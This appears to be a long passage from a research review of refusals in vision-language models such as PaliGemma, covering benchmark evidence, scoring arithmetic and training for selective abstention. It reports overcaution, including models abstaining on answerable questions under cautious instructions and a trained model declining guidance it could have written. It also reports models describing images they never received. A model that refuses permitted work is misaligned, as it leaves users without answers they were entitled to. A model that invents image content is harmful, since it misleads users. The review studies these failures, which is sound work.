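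Zong and colleagues also tested the effect of the weights alone by giving Vicuna and the original LLaVA the same text without any image. On safe prompts from XSTest that merely sound dangerous, the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna refused 26.0% and LLaVA 8.8%. On unsafe prompts, the rates were 90.5% and 73.5%. LLaVA's multimodal tuning had weakened the refusals it inherited from Vicuna. If PaliGemma's training also weakened any refusals in Gemma 2B, PaliGemma is less likely to have inherited its apology, although its training data was very different from LLaVA's.

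### Taking the image away

In the blank-image study, the pictures were irrelevant to the requests. Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite case in *OneScene-Bench* by removing pictures that the questions needed. In their benchmark, the model normally sees two photographs of the same scene and has to count objects, decide whether the photographs are consistent with each other, or say which of two objects is closer to a third. In the no-image test, the prompts still began with "These two images".

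Gemma-4-31B refused all 300 consistency questions and 293 of the 300 spatial ones, but only 21 of the 700 counting questions. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B refused none of the 1,300 questions. The researchers counted a refusal only if the model explicitly said that it couldn't answer without the missing visual information. The refusals were therefore correct, but they earned no credit on the benchmark. Gemma's accuracy on the spatial questions fell from 86.3% to 1.7%, while Qwen still scored 63.7% by guessing.

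Suhas and colleagues conclude that models differ in whether they recognise when they need visual information. That doesn't explain why Gemma answered nearly all the counting questions, which needed the photographs just as much. The instructions may be the reason. All three prompts specified an answer format, but only the counting prompt also told the model to give "no explanation", which hardly allows it to say that the images are missing.

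Research on other models also suggests that instructions can suppress this kind of refusal. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images they hadn't received. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions typical of benchmark tests, most models did so 90 to 100% of the time. The three models that never refused in OneScene-Bench are therefore not unusual. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proposes training to correct this behavior.

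### Refusing when the answer is visible

A model can also refuse when the picture contains the answer. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) kept the picture and question the same and changed only the instruction. They either asked only for a concise answer, or described the model as "safe and cautious" and told it to abstain unless the evidence was clearly visible. They used 2,000 picture-question pairs from each of three benchmarks: VQAv2 and GQA, which contain general questions about pictures, and POPE, which contains questions about whether particular objects are present.

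| Model | VQAv2, normal → cautious | GQA, normal → cautious | POPE, normal → cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0% → 32% | 0% → 28% | 0% → 56% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0% → 13% | 0% → 3% | 0% → 4% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 7% → 44% | 4% → 40% | 6% → 36% |

Some of these abstentions may be answers. The researchers identified abstentions by searching replies for phrases such as "not visible", "unclear" and "sorry". In one POPE example, Qwen answered "No" when asked whether there was a car in the picture, then "Not visible" under the cautious instruction. The second reply could also mean that there was no car, but they counted it as an abstention.

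Gupta and Chakraborty argue that the models still had the visual information when they abstained. To test this, they blurred each picture heavily and measured how much the score of the reply's first word changed. The picture still influenced that word when the models abstained. But in those cases the word is part of the refusal, so the test shows only that the picture affected the refusal, not that the model had the right answer.

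Their intervention is better evidence. They found a direction in the model's activations associated with abstaining and subtracted it while the model generated its reply, leaving the cautious instruction in place. On VQAv2, Qwen's abstentions fell from 32% to 9%, its correct answers rose from 63% to 81%, and its wrong answers rose from 5% to 10%. Most of the additional answers were right, so Qwen had often abstained on questions it could answer correctly.

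On POPE, Qwen's abstentions fell from 56% to 1%, but correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30, which is no better than guessing on yes/no questions. (The published shares after the intervention add up to 102%, so these figures are approximate.) Phi-3-Vision did much better on the same benchmark, with correct answers rising from 55% to 85% and wrong ones falling from 9% to 5%. The models sometimes abstained when they could have answered correctly, but the results don't show that this is true of abstentions in general.

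Like the cautious instruction, the VisionTrap prompt allowed for uncertain answers, so it could have made PaliGemma refuse questions it was able to answer. However, the prompt didn't contain the apology. The cautious instruction included a sentence for abstaining, but Phi-3-Vision sometimes used a different refusal. When asked about the colour of a bench, for example, it answered, "I am sorry, I can't assist with that." An instruction to be careful can evidently trigger a stock refusal that the model learned elsewhere.

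### What a blank picture could reveal about PaliGemma

Every VisionTrap question came with an image, so the mere presence of an image can't explain why PaliGemma gave the canned refusal to some questions and not others. It could only have made refusals more or less common overall.

Researchers could repeat the same 500 prompts with a blank picture in place of each surreal one. If PaliGemma still refused about half of them, the surreal pictures probably weren't the trigger, leaving the questions, the answer options and the long prompt as possible causes. Results from prompts with no picture would be harder to interpret, because the missing picture would be another difference from the prompts PaliGemma was trained on.

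## How much do refusals lower measured scores?

Most benchmarks give no credit for a refusal, so a model that refuses often can score badly even if it could have answered correctly. No known study has given PaliGemma and Gemma the same questions, so nobody knows how many points PaliGemma loses through its canned refusal. But we can calculate the most that a model could lose through refusals, and comparisons of other VLMs with the language models they are built on show what else lowers scores.

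### Splitting a gap in scores

Let r be the share of questions a model refuses and a its accuracy on the questions it answers. If refusals earn nothing, then

score = (1 − r) × a

Write r₀ and a₀ for the underlying language model, and r and a for the VLM. The gap between their scores is

(1 − r₀)a₀ − (1 − r)a = (r − r₀)a₀ + (1 − r)(a₀ − a)

The right-hand side comes from adding and subtracting (1 − r)a₀. The first term is the loss from refusing more often, and the second is the loss from answering less accurately.

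Suppose the language model never refuses and gets 60% right, while the VLM refuses 30% of the questions and gets 58% of the rest right. The VLM then scores 0.70 × 58% = 40.6%, which is 19.4 points lower. Refusing accounts for 0.30 × 60 = 18 of those points, and lower accuracy on the questions it answers accounts for the other 0.70 × 2 = 1.4.

The split depends on which model's accuracy we use to value each extra refusal. The formula uses the language model's accuracy. Using the VLM's instead gives 17.4 points for refusing and 2.0 for accuracy, which hardly changes the result here. But if the VLM's accuracy were only 20%, refusing would account for 18 points of a 46-point gap using the language model's accuracy, or 6 using the VLM's.

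### What would the VLM have scored without refusing?

The 18 points are not yet a causal effect, because they assume that the VLM would have got 60% of the refused questions right. It may have refused the hardest ones. If x is the accuracy it would have had on them, its score without refusals is

40.6% + 30% × x

If the VLM had answered every question, it would have scored between 40.6%, with all the refused questions wrong, and 70.6%, with all of them right. Refusals therefore lower its score by between 0 and 30 points. If we assume that the refused questions are at least as hard for the VLM as the others, it would get at most 58% of them right, and the upper bound on its score also falls to 58%. In a test with four options, guessing would get a quarter of the refused questions right on average, for an expected score of about 48%.

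Gupta and Chakraborty's experiment on weakening abstentions in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct gives a rough idea of how much refusals lower scores. If the model's other replies stayed the same, it correctly answered about 78% of the VQAv2 questions it no longer refused, compared with 93% of those it had already been answering. The refused questions were harder, but the model could still answer most of them. On the POPE questions it no longer refused, it did no better than chance. These figures may not apply to PaliGemma, because the Qwen model was instruction-tuned and had been told to be cautious.

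### How scoring can hide refusals

The same VLM can get very different scores depending on how a benchmark treats its refusals.

| Scoring method | Effect of a refusal | VLM's score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference answer | Counts as wrong | 40.6% |
| Most likely of several fixed options | Cannot occur | Between 40.6% and 70.6%, if its other answers stay the same |
| Language model as judge | Depends on the judge's instructions | 40.6% if the judge marks refusals wrong |
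| Dropping refused questions | Leaves the score entirely | 58.0% |

Dropping refused questions would shrink the gap between the VLM and the language model from 19.4 points to 2. The 2-point gap is a fair comparison of accuracy only if the refused questions are about as hard as the others. When refusals are dropped, a VLM that refused every difficult question would score higher, so researchers who drop them also need to report how many there were.

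In practice, "exact match" scoring often accepts replies that don't match the reference answer exactly. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) compared a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M. On VQAv2, Erol counted a reply as correct if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it.

One of the questions was "Are the boats seaworthy?", with "yes" as the reference answer. SmolVLM2 replied that they were not, and Qwen replied that it was "not possible to definitively determine" this from the image alone. Both replies were marked wrong, although Qwen's was an abstention, arguably a justified one.

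Erol's classification of errors has no category for refusals either. Its categories are missing an object, describing it wrongly, relying on what is typical, misjudging position or number, and other errors. Erol classified both boat replies as describing an object wrongly. Qwen's accuracy of 55.6% therefore can't be split into a refusal rate and an accuracy on answered questions.

The matching rule could also mark a refusal as correct. Taken literally, it would accept both Qwen's reply and PaliGemma's canned refusal if the reference answer were "no", because both contain the word "not", which begins with "no". It would also accept PaliGemma's refusal if the answer were "train", because the refusal contains "trained".

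The format of a question can change the refusal rate. *VisBias* (2025) tested five VLMs for social bias. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused its multiple-choice questions, but all five models answered its yes/no questions. These were probably safety refusals, but they show that a refusal rate measured with one format may not apply to another.

A low score alone is poor evidence of frequent refusals, because free-text replies also lose points for formatting errors and failures to follow instructions. *Blinded by Language* found that multimodal models were 10 to 15% less accurate than their own image encoders at tasks such as recognising objects, and attributes part of this gap to free-text scoring.

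### Two benchmarks where models refused

*MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more than 50 VLMs could extract private details from pictures and link them to a particular person. The benchmark has 7,414 questions and uses 40 invented people for the linking tasks. Refusals and wrong answers both count as failures, but a higher score means a greater privacy risk, so a model that refused everything would look very safe.

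That makes sense for measuring how much harm a model could do, but it makes the score a poor measure of ability. GLM-4.1V-9B, for example, extracted private information correctly from only 0.9% of the English examples. Yet it was among the better open models at marking where private details appeared in a picture, so poor vision is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The model may have refused or used the wrong format. Sun and colleagues report refusal rates separately from the risk scores, so readers can check whether refusals contributed to the low score.

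*HourVideo* (Chandrasegaran, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) provides an older example. Its benchmark has 12,976 five-option multiple-choice questions about videos lasting 20 minutes to two hours. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 37.3%, compared with 85.0% for human experts and 20% for random guessing. Its reported refusal rate was 16.45%.

If Gemini's reported score of 37.3% counts refusals as wrong, Gemini was correct on 44.6% of the questions it answered. Without refusing, it would have scored between 37.3% and about 54%, or about 41% if it had guessed on the questions it refused. If the 37.3% leaves out the refused questions, Gemini's score on the whole benchmark was only 31.2%. Either way, refusals explain less than half of the gap between Gemini and the human experts.

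The researchers also put all the questions about one video and one type of task into a single prompt, with some exceptions. Gemini could therefore have lost points on several questions by refusing once, including some it would have answered if asked separately.

### VLMs and their language models on the same text

The cleanest way to measure the effect of visual training is to give a VLM and its language model identical text. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) did this with seven pairs of models in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*. They wrote descriptions of scenes and asked yes/no questions that required knowledge of categories, such as whether a scene with a dog contained any mammals. A model got credit only if it also answered "no" to four versions of the question that named something else.

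All the VLMs except LLaVA-1.5 (six of the seven) did better than the language models they were built on, even though the test included no pictures. Further tests suggested that visual training had barely changed the models' knowledge of categories but had made them better at using it to answer questions.

One of the pairs, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 11B Vision, contains only base models, so it is the closest published parallel to Gemma and PaliGemma. But Qin and colleagues allowed only "yes" and "no" as outputs, so no model could refuse. Their results show that visual training doesn't always lower scores on text, but provide no evidence about refusals.

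The same study shows that a base VLM can do badly on pictures without refusing. On the original yes/no questions, where guessing would score 50%, the base Llama 3.2 Vision answered 63% correctly with a picture and 91% with a written description. Its instruction-tuned version scored 79% and 92%. So if PaliGemma did poorly on a picture benchmark, refusals would not be the only plausible cause.

*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) also gave LLaVA and Vicuna the same text-only multiple-choice questions, taken from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU and the science benchmark ARC. LLaVA's confidence predicted whether its answers were correct much less reliably than Vicuna's did. Evidently, a VLM without a picture can behave differently from its language model, so we can't assume that PaliGemma would answer text questions as Gemma does.

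### Facts about things in pictures

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, compared how well 14 VLMs and their language models recalled facts. The language model might get the name "Perito Moreno Glacier" and have to say which country it is in, while the VLM would get a photograph of the glacier and the same question. Eleven of the 14 VLMs were less accurate than their language models. (Five of the 14 were trained on pictures and text from the start and have no separate language model.)

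The table gives the accuracy (%) of some of the pairs, first when they answered directly and then when the prompt asked for a few sentences of reasoning.

| VLM | Language model | Direct: language model | Direct: VLM | Reasoning: language model | Reasoning: VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 2 13B chat | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral NeMo | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 31 | 42 | 40 |
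| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |

The LLaVA pair isn't an exact match, because LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna, not Llama's own chat model. So some of the 16-point gap could come from differences between those two language models.

Venhoff and colleagues report no refusal rates. They first asked each VLM to name the thing in the picture and discarded the question if the name was wrong. A refusal at this stage would therefore have removed the question from the results, while a later refusal would have counted as a wrong answer.

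Some evidence suggests that refusals weren't a major problem at the first stage. About 24% of Pixtral-12B's examples were discarded, and the researchers read 100 of them. They found names that were worded differently, too vague, close but wrong, or occasionally far off, and they don't mention refusals.

The researchers themselves attribute the gap to some VLMs recognising the thing in the picture too late. Language models look up facts about a name in their early layers, but in the LLaVA models a usable representation of the pictured thing appears only in the middle or late layers. The researchers tested this explanation on questions that the language model got right and LLaVA got wrong. Copying the language model's early-layer outputs into LLaVA corrected an average of 35% of the answers, compared with 16% when the outputs were copied to random positions. This is evidence that part of the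 gap has a cause other than refusal.

The gains from reasoning also suggest that the VLMs retained some of the facts missing from their direct answers. Pixtral-12B scored below the language model it is built on when answering directly, but above it after reasoning.

In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) asked VLMs about famous people, landmarks, paintings and logos, either naming the subject or showing a picture of it. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 45.3% right with names and 27.6% with pictures, while Qwen2-VL got 47.6% and 43.3%. Each model had the same weights in both conditions, so changes from visual training can't explain these drops.

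Cohen and colleagues also used only subjects that the model could identify from the picture, which left 925 of 15,395 for LLaVA. They don't report refusals. One common mistake was giving the subject's own name when asked for a spouse, parent, sibling or child. Because this is a wrong answer, it would lower *a* in the formula rather than raise *r*.

### Loss of language ability

Visual training can also damage a model's ability to handle text. PaliGemma is an obvious candidate for this damage, because Beyer and colleagues didn't freeze its language model during image training. If PaliGemma scores lower than Gemma, the cause could therefore be lost ability, even if PaliGemma also refused some questions.

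*Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) measured this loss by extracting the language model from several finished VLMs and testing it on nine text tasks. To check whether any further training would do similar damage, it also compared two models related to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one trained further on text and the other the vision-language version. The text-only model lost much less ability on four tasks where the format of the answer matters, so visual training, or the data that came with it, is a more likely cause than extra training alone.

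*Projector Is All You Train* (2026), a study of models that take three-dimensional shapes as input, reports the most extreme loss. A Llama model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86.96 to 0.61 after joint training on 3D data. The model could no longer write coherent answers to open-ended questions. Reading the outputs ruled out the possibility that it was refusing nearly every problem, which could also have produced such a low score.

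Including text-only examples in the training data can reduce the drop in scores. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that making 17% of the training data text-only reduced the drop on Basque text for its Basque VLMs, but they still performed considerably worse than the original language models.

A model can score lower on a test and still have the ability being tested. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) trained VLMs on one narrow task after another. Some models did much worse on other tests after learning to count objects, then partly recovered while learning the next task. The abilities measured by those tests had probably survived in some form, and the counting training may have changed how the models answered.

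Lost ability could also cause refusals. If visual training made PaliGemma less sure of the right answer, greedy decoding could pick the canned refusal even if the refusal had become no more probable. The formula would then attribute the lost points to refusing rather than to lost ability.

### A paired test for PaliGemma

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of refusals. A better test would start with "minimal pairs", the term *A failure of Imagination* (2026) uses for the same language model before and after visual training. That study used models from the Qwen, Mistral and LLaVA families, but Gemma 2B and PaliGemma would also work. The three sizes of PaliGemma 2 would too, since Hugging Face says they were built from the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

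Researchers would give both models in a pair the same text questions, all answerable without a picture, and label every reply as right, wrong or a refusal. Averages for each model aren't enough, because we need to know how the language model did on the particular questions that the VLM refused. Here is an invented result for 1,000 questions that matches the earlier example:

| | VLM right | VLM wrong | VLM refuses |
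|---|---|---|---|
| Language model right | 380 | 70 | 150 |
| Language model wrong | 26 | 224 | 150 |

The language model gets 600 right and the VLM 406, so the gap is still 19.4 points. But the VLM refused only 150 questions that the language model got right, so refusals account for at most 15 points of the gap if we take the language model's answers as the standard. The original formula gave 18 because it used 60% as the language model's accuracy on the refused questions, when the actual figure was 50%. The other 4.4 points come from the questions the VLM answered, where only the language model was right on 70 and only the VLM was right on 26.

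*Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* sorted 541 instruction-following prompts by whether each model passed. Separating refusals from other failures would give the same breakdown as the table above.

The table still can't show whether the VLM would have answered the refused questions correctly. To estimate that, researchers could use the likelihood test described earlier, with four answer options for each refused question. If the VLM picked the right option for 165 of the 300, its score without refusals would be about 57.1%, and refusing would have lowered it by 16.5 points. If it picked the right option for only 75, as expected from guessing, lost ability would be a better explanation for the low score. The researchers would also need to test the questions the VLM answered, to check that this method gives similar results to free text.

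Choosing the prompt is harder because PaliGemma takes a picture and a short prefix such as "answer en", while raw Gemma often needs worked examples to answer in the right form. Giving each model the format that suits it would mix the effect of the prompt with the effect of visual training. A safer test would use both formats for both models, and run PaliGemma both with a blank picture and with none.

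Testing both the pretrained and the mix checkpoint would show when the loss arises. If the pretrained checkpoint scored below Gemma without refusing, and the mix checkpoint refused many questions, visual pretraining would have reduced accuracy and fine-tuning would have added the refusals. Saadat and colleagues' counts of canned refusals can't be used to separate the two stages, because they tested one checkpoint, without saying which, on questions with no correct option.

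## Can a model be trained to decline only what it cannot answer?

Google recommends fine-tuning PaliGemma's pretrained checkpoints on the user's own task, which takes little data. Beyer and colleagues found that 256 examples brought most tasks within 20% of the full-data score, and 4,096 brought most within 10%. These are best-case figures, because the researchers tried various training settings with five random seeds each and reported the best run. Scores on some tasks varied a lot between runs.

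Fine-tuning on ordinary answers would probably make canned refusals rarer, since every example raises the probability of answering. But it could also teach the model to answer everything. In one experiment, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions shown with the right pictures. The model's false refusals fell from 1.6% to zero, but its unsupported answers about blank or wrong pictures rose from 44.7% to 96.4%.

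Something else must therefore lead a model to decline, either its instructions or its training data. Researchers have tried both approaches on instruction-tuned VLMs, but no known study has tried either on PaliGemma.

### Telling a model when to refuse

Suresh and colleagues gave three VLMs their 900 unanswerable questions with different instructions, keeping each picture and question the same. One told the model to refuse if the picture lacked enough evidence. Another mentioned only harmful requests, and a third told the model to refuse anything that "should not be answered". Each instruction came either before or after the question.

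A language model then classified each reply as an attempted answer or as an evidence-based, safety or generic refusal. The table shows the total refusal rates (%) with no instruction and with the evidence instruction. The last two columns are for the same models after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example replies.

| Model | No instruction | Instruction before question | Instruction after question | Fine-tuned, no instruction | Fine-tuned, instruction before question |
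|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 87.7 | 99.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 65.4 | 57.3 | 90.3 | 98.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 65.0 | 79.9 | 94.9 | 99.9 |

The safety instruction had much less effect, changing refusal rates by −2.3 to +13.2 percentage points. This makes sense, because the questions were harmless.

The overall refusal rates don't show how many individual decisions changed. Moving the evidence instruction from before the question to after it lowered InternVL3-2B's refusal rate by only 7.6 points, but the model switched from refusing to answering on 113 questions and from answering to refusing on 45. Across all models and instructions, the move reversed 13.7 to 23.6% of decisions. The evidence in the pictures hadn't changed, so these decisions must have depended partly on the prompt.

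Fine-tuning raised refusals much more than instructions did, but up to 30.8% of the fine-tuned InternVL3-2B's replies contained both a refusal and an attempted answer. Three other methods, which trained the models on pairs of better and worse replies, varied widely in their effect. Without an instruction, ORPO produced refusal rates of 83.9 to 94.2%, while SimPO raised them by at most about 6 percentage points. DPO raised Qwen's rate to 88.7% but InternVL3-8B's only to 31.1%.

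Since all 900 questions were unanswerable, a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. As a control, Suresh and colleagues asked the trained models to describe 176 pictures, and none refused. Accuracy on MMMU, a benchmark covering many academic subjects, didn't measurably change. These results show that the models hadn't learned to refuse everything, but a request to describe a picture is very different from the questions they had learned to refuse. Answerable questions that closely resemble the unanswerable ones would be a harder test.

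### The same question with the wrong picture

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* uses this kind of matched comparison in training as well as testing. The researchers argue that ordinary training barely discourages a VLM from guessing without looking. If Q is the question, V the picture and A the answer, the best model that ignores pictures has a higher average loss than the best model that uses them, by

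I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H measures uncertainty about the answer, so the difference is how much the picture reduces that uncertainty once the question is known. The difference is small when the answer is easy to guess from the question alone. On 46.1% of the questions in the study, at least one of five models answered correctly without the picture.

The proposed training has two stages. The first trains only the layer connecting the image encoder to the language model, so that questions match their own pictures better than other pictures. The second trains small additions to the language model on 3,000 questions, each shown with four pictures: the right one, a blank one, a wrong one from the same field (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong one from another field. The model has to answer when shown the right picture and decline when shown any of the others. Because the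 question is the same each time, the model can't learn when to refuse from the wording alone.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average results of four training runs were as follows.

| Picture | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Unsupported answers | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another field | Unsupported answers | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same field | Unsupported answers | 37.5% | 24.4% |
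| Right | False refusals | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Across ten models and 15 training runs, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 45.0–88.2% before training to 2.9–18.1% after. A check against human labels suggested that the automatic judge overcounts unsupported answers, so the true rates are probably lower. The run with the lowest rate, on InternVL3-8B, also refused 44.3% of questions shown with the right picture. Another run that differed only in its random seed refused 6.2% of such questions and gave 13.5% unsupported answers. The random seed alone can therefore substantially change how often a trained model refuses questions it has the right picture for.

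Developers can adjust the balance between false refusals and unsupported answers without retraining the model, by changing the score of the refusal's first token. When the researchers did this with one Qwen model, its false refusals fell from 29.2% to 10.0%, while its unsupported answers rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. Lowering the score of "Sorry" in PaliGemma might similarly reduce its canned refusals, but some of the answers that replaced them could be wrong.

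The training examples also determined which problems the model detected. When the researchers replaced the blank and wrong pictures in training with unanswerable questions about the right picture, the model gave unsupported answers for 77.3% of the blank and wrong pictures in the test, compared with 6.1% after training on all four kinds of picture. A model trained to detect wrong pictures may therefore still fail to detect ambiguous wording.

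### Refusing part of a question

*Knowing What Not to Answer* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) introduces KoNA, a benchmark of 3,100 instances, each pairing one picture with three versions of a question. The single version calls for a refusal or correction, the compound version adds a part the model can answer, and the contrast version is fully answerable.

One compound question is what large object lies in front of "the four elephants". If there aren't four, the model should correct the number and still name the object. Refusing the whole question counts as a failure, so PaliGemma's canned refusal would fail on every compound question.

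KoNA covers false premises, details the picture doesn't show, facts no picture could establish, harmful requests, and tasks the model can't perform. The last category is the closest to a scope refusal. Two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rarely declined such tasks by default, handling only 25% and 12% of the single questions in this category correctly. Gemini reached 98% when the prompt explained when to refuse.

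Kim and colleagues also trained two small models on 1,300 examples, mostly compound questions. The table shows the percentage of questions that versions of InternVL3-2B handled correctly. The figures for single and compound questions are averages over the five categories.

| Version | Single | Compound | Fully answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 10 | 77 |
| Fine-tuned without answerable examples | 88 | 89 | 38 |
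| Fine-tuned with answerable examples | 88 | 88 | 60 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 92 | 90 | 70 |

The two fine-tuned versions are almost equally good at declining, so the first version's loss in performance shows only on answerable questions. Adding just 100 answerable examples recovered more than half of that loss. The mix of training examples matters a great deal, as it did in the text-only studies of refusal data.

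Even the final version sometimes refused too much. When a prompt asked for a description of a barber's razor and then for an actual shave, one trained model described the razor and correctly declined to perform the shave. But it also declined to give step-by-step guidance, which it could have written.

### How many correct answers does abstention cost?

Overall accuracy can hide lost answers, because a newly trained model also corrects some old mistakes. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, counted the losses directly. Zhang fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on answerable multiple-choice questions and then compared ways of adding abstention. The aim was to maximise correct abstentions while keeping

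L ≤ ε

where L is the share of answerable questions on which the model loses a previously correct answer, and ε is a limit set in advance.

Zhang's method, ReFrain, leaves the model unchanged. A simple classifier uses the scores for the first output token to estimate whether the question is answerable. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system replaces the answer with "none of the above", an option in every question. Zhang chose the threshold on separate answerable questions so that losses on them stayed within the limit. The test had 5,626 answerable questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones.

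| Method | Correct abstentions | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| No added abstention | 54.6% | – |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed when setting the threshold | 61.9% | 0 |
| ReFrain, 0.5% losses allowed | 74.1% | 8 |
| Training the model to abstain | 87.5% | 140 |
| ReFrain's classifier at its default threshold | 92.2% | 298 |

A model can therefore keep almost all of its correct answers when it declines questions, but in this test a model that did so failed to decline at least a quarter of the unanswerable ones. Training made the model decline more of them, but it lost 140 correct answers while correcting 33 wrong ones. The difference between training and ReFrain was smaller on another 912 answerable questions about new pictures, where training lost four correct answers and corrected five wrong ones, and ReFrain lost none. Free-text questions may be harder, because they don't offer "none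 of the above" as an answer.

### Is a fixed refusal a good idea?

PaliGemma's canned sentence warns people that they may be using the model for something it wasn't trained to do, and it may prevent an invented answer. Because the sentence is fixed, a program can also recognise it easily and pass the question to a person or a better model.

Training a model to use the same refusal sentence every time doesn't seem to make it worse at deciding when to refuse. The main training version in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* used two refusals, one saying that the picture was blank and the other that it didn't show what the question asked about. A version with a single refusal for both cases gave almost the same rate of unsupported answers (5.5%, compared with 6.1%).

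But this result also weakens the case for a single sentence, since two sentences worked just as well and were more useful. Someone who learns that the picture is blank can upload it again. A user who gets PaliGemma's apology doesn't learn what to change, and the model may have been able to do what they asked. The artwork in MoonRide's thread may be an example, since the mix checkpoint could apparently caption it.

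The specific reason a model gives for declining may not be the real one, though. When Suresh and colleagues moved an instruction, 20.9 to 32.1% of replies changed class, which includes changes from one stated reason to another.

The more serious problem with PaliGemma's refusal is that nobody has published how often it appears on answerable questions. ReFrain also gives one fixed reply, but Zhang measured how many correct answers were lost as a result. A fixed refusal is a reasonable fallback if its developers have measured this loss. Otherwise, a user can't tell whether the refusal is a useful warning or a mistake.

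### When is it better to ask?

A refusal is a poor response if the user could easily supply the missing information. "How big is it?" needs only the name of an object, and "What is in the bottle?" might need another photograph that shows a label. *Say It My Way* (2026) studied blind people using Be My AI, an assistant that answers questions about photographs. Participants resolved 10.44% of the unanswerable cases in their diaries by sending more photos. Asking for more information won't help if nobody has it, or if the model can't do the task.

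Researchers disagree about whether a model should refuse ambiguous cases. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) holds that a model should abstain if several answers are equally defensible. *HumblePRM* (2026), which concerns pictures that may or may not be unsafe, counts refusing an ambiguous case as correct only if the model refuses because of the ambiguity.

*AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) recommends that a model answer directly if the question is clear or the context makes the intended object obvious, list the answers if there are two or three possible objects, and ask which one is meant if there are many. Refusal isn't one of its recommended responses. A majority of people chose the recommended response in 98 of 100 cases where it was to answer directly, but in only 64 of 100 where it was to list the answers or ask.

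Without special training, instruction-tuned VLMs usually answer ambiguous questions. When given no instruction, the models tested by Suresh and colleagues refused only 4.9 to 17.3% of vague questions, compared with 28.2 to 71.3% of questions with false premises. So ambiguous wording doesn't strongly trigger refusal in these models. They also rarely ask for clarification. In Jang and Kim's main test, every model not trained on the dataset, including GPT-5, did so in fewer than 6% of the most ambiguous cases, while two small models trained on it did so in 78.0% and 86.3%.

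Asking for clarification can lead to better answers. In a follow-up test of 100 highly ambiguous cases, Jang and Kim gave their two trained models one clarifying hint per case, and they answered 73% and 80% of the cases correctly. GPT-5 wrote the hints, so hints from real users might be less helpful.

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared asking clarifying questions with answering immediately. They took clear questions and made them ambiguous, so they knew what the user wanted. GPT-4 played the user and answered up to three clarifying questions with "yes" or "no". Their 13-billion-parameter model scored 37.9 when it could ask and 31.6 when it had to answer at once. Some of the gain may have come from the extra text about the picture, since giving the model a caption instead of the conversation raised the score from 31.6 to 33.3.

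When the model asked for clarification, the question was ambiguous 94% of the time, but it asked about only 54% of the ambiguous questions. Many models trained to refuse have the opposite problem, declining most of the questions they should but also some they could answer.

Pushing a model to ask more often can cause a similar problem. *AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) combined an instruction to ask with a change to the model's internal activations. Qwen3-VL-8B then asked about 92% of ambiguous questions, up from 44% with the instruction alone. But the combination also made models ask for clarification, or list several answers, when the question was clear. *AmbiSteer* then added a classifier to predict whether each question was ambiguous, and used the prediction to decide how to change the activations. Across three models, this raised the share of questions handled appropriately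 from 59.0% to 77.0%.

PaliGemma would have more trouble using the answer to a clarifying question, because its documentation describes no training on conversations. The user would probably have to submit a new, clearer question. But they would know what to add after reading "Which object do you mean?", which they wouldn't after the canned refusal. Teaching PaliGemma to ask seems feasible, because Jang and Kim's training set has about 3,600 examples, close to the 4,096 that brought most of PaliGemma's tasks within 10% of their full-data scores.
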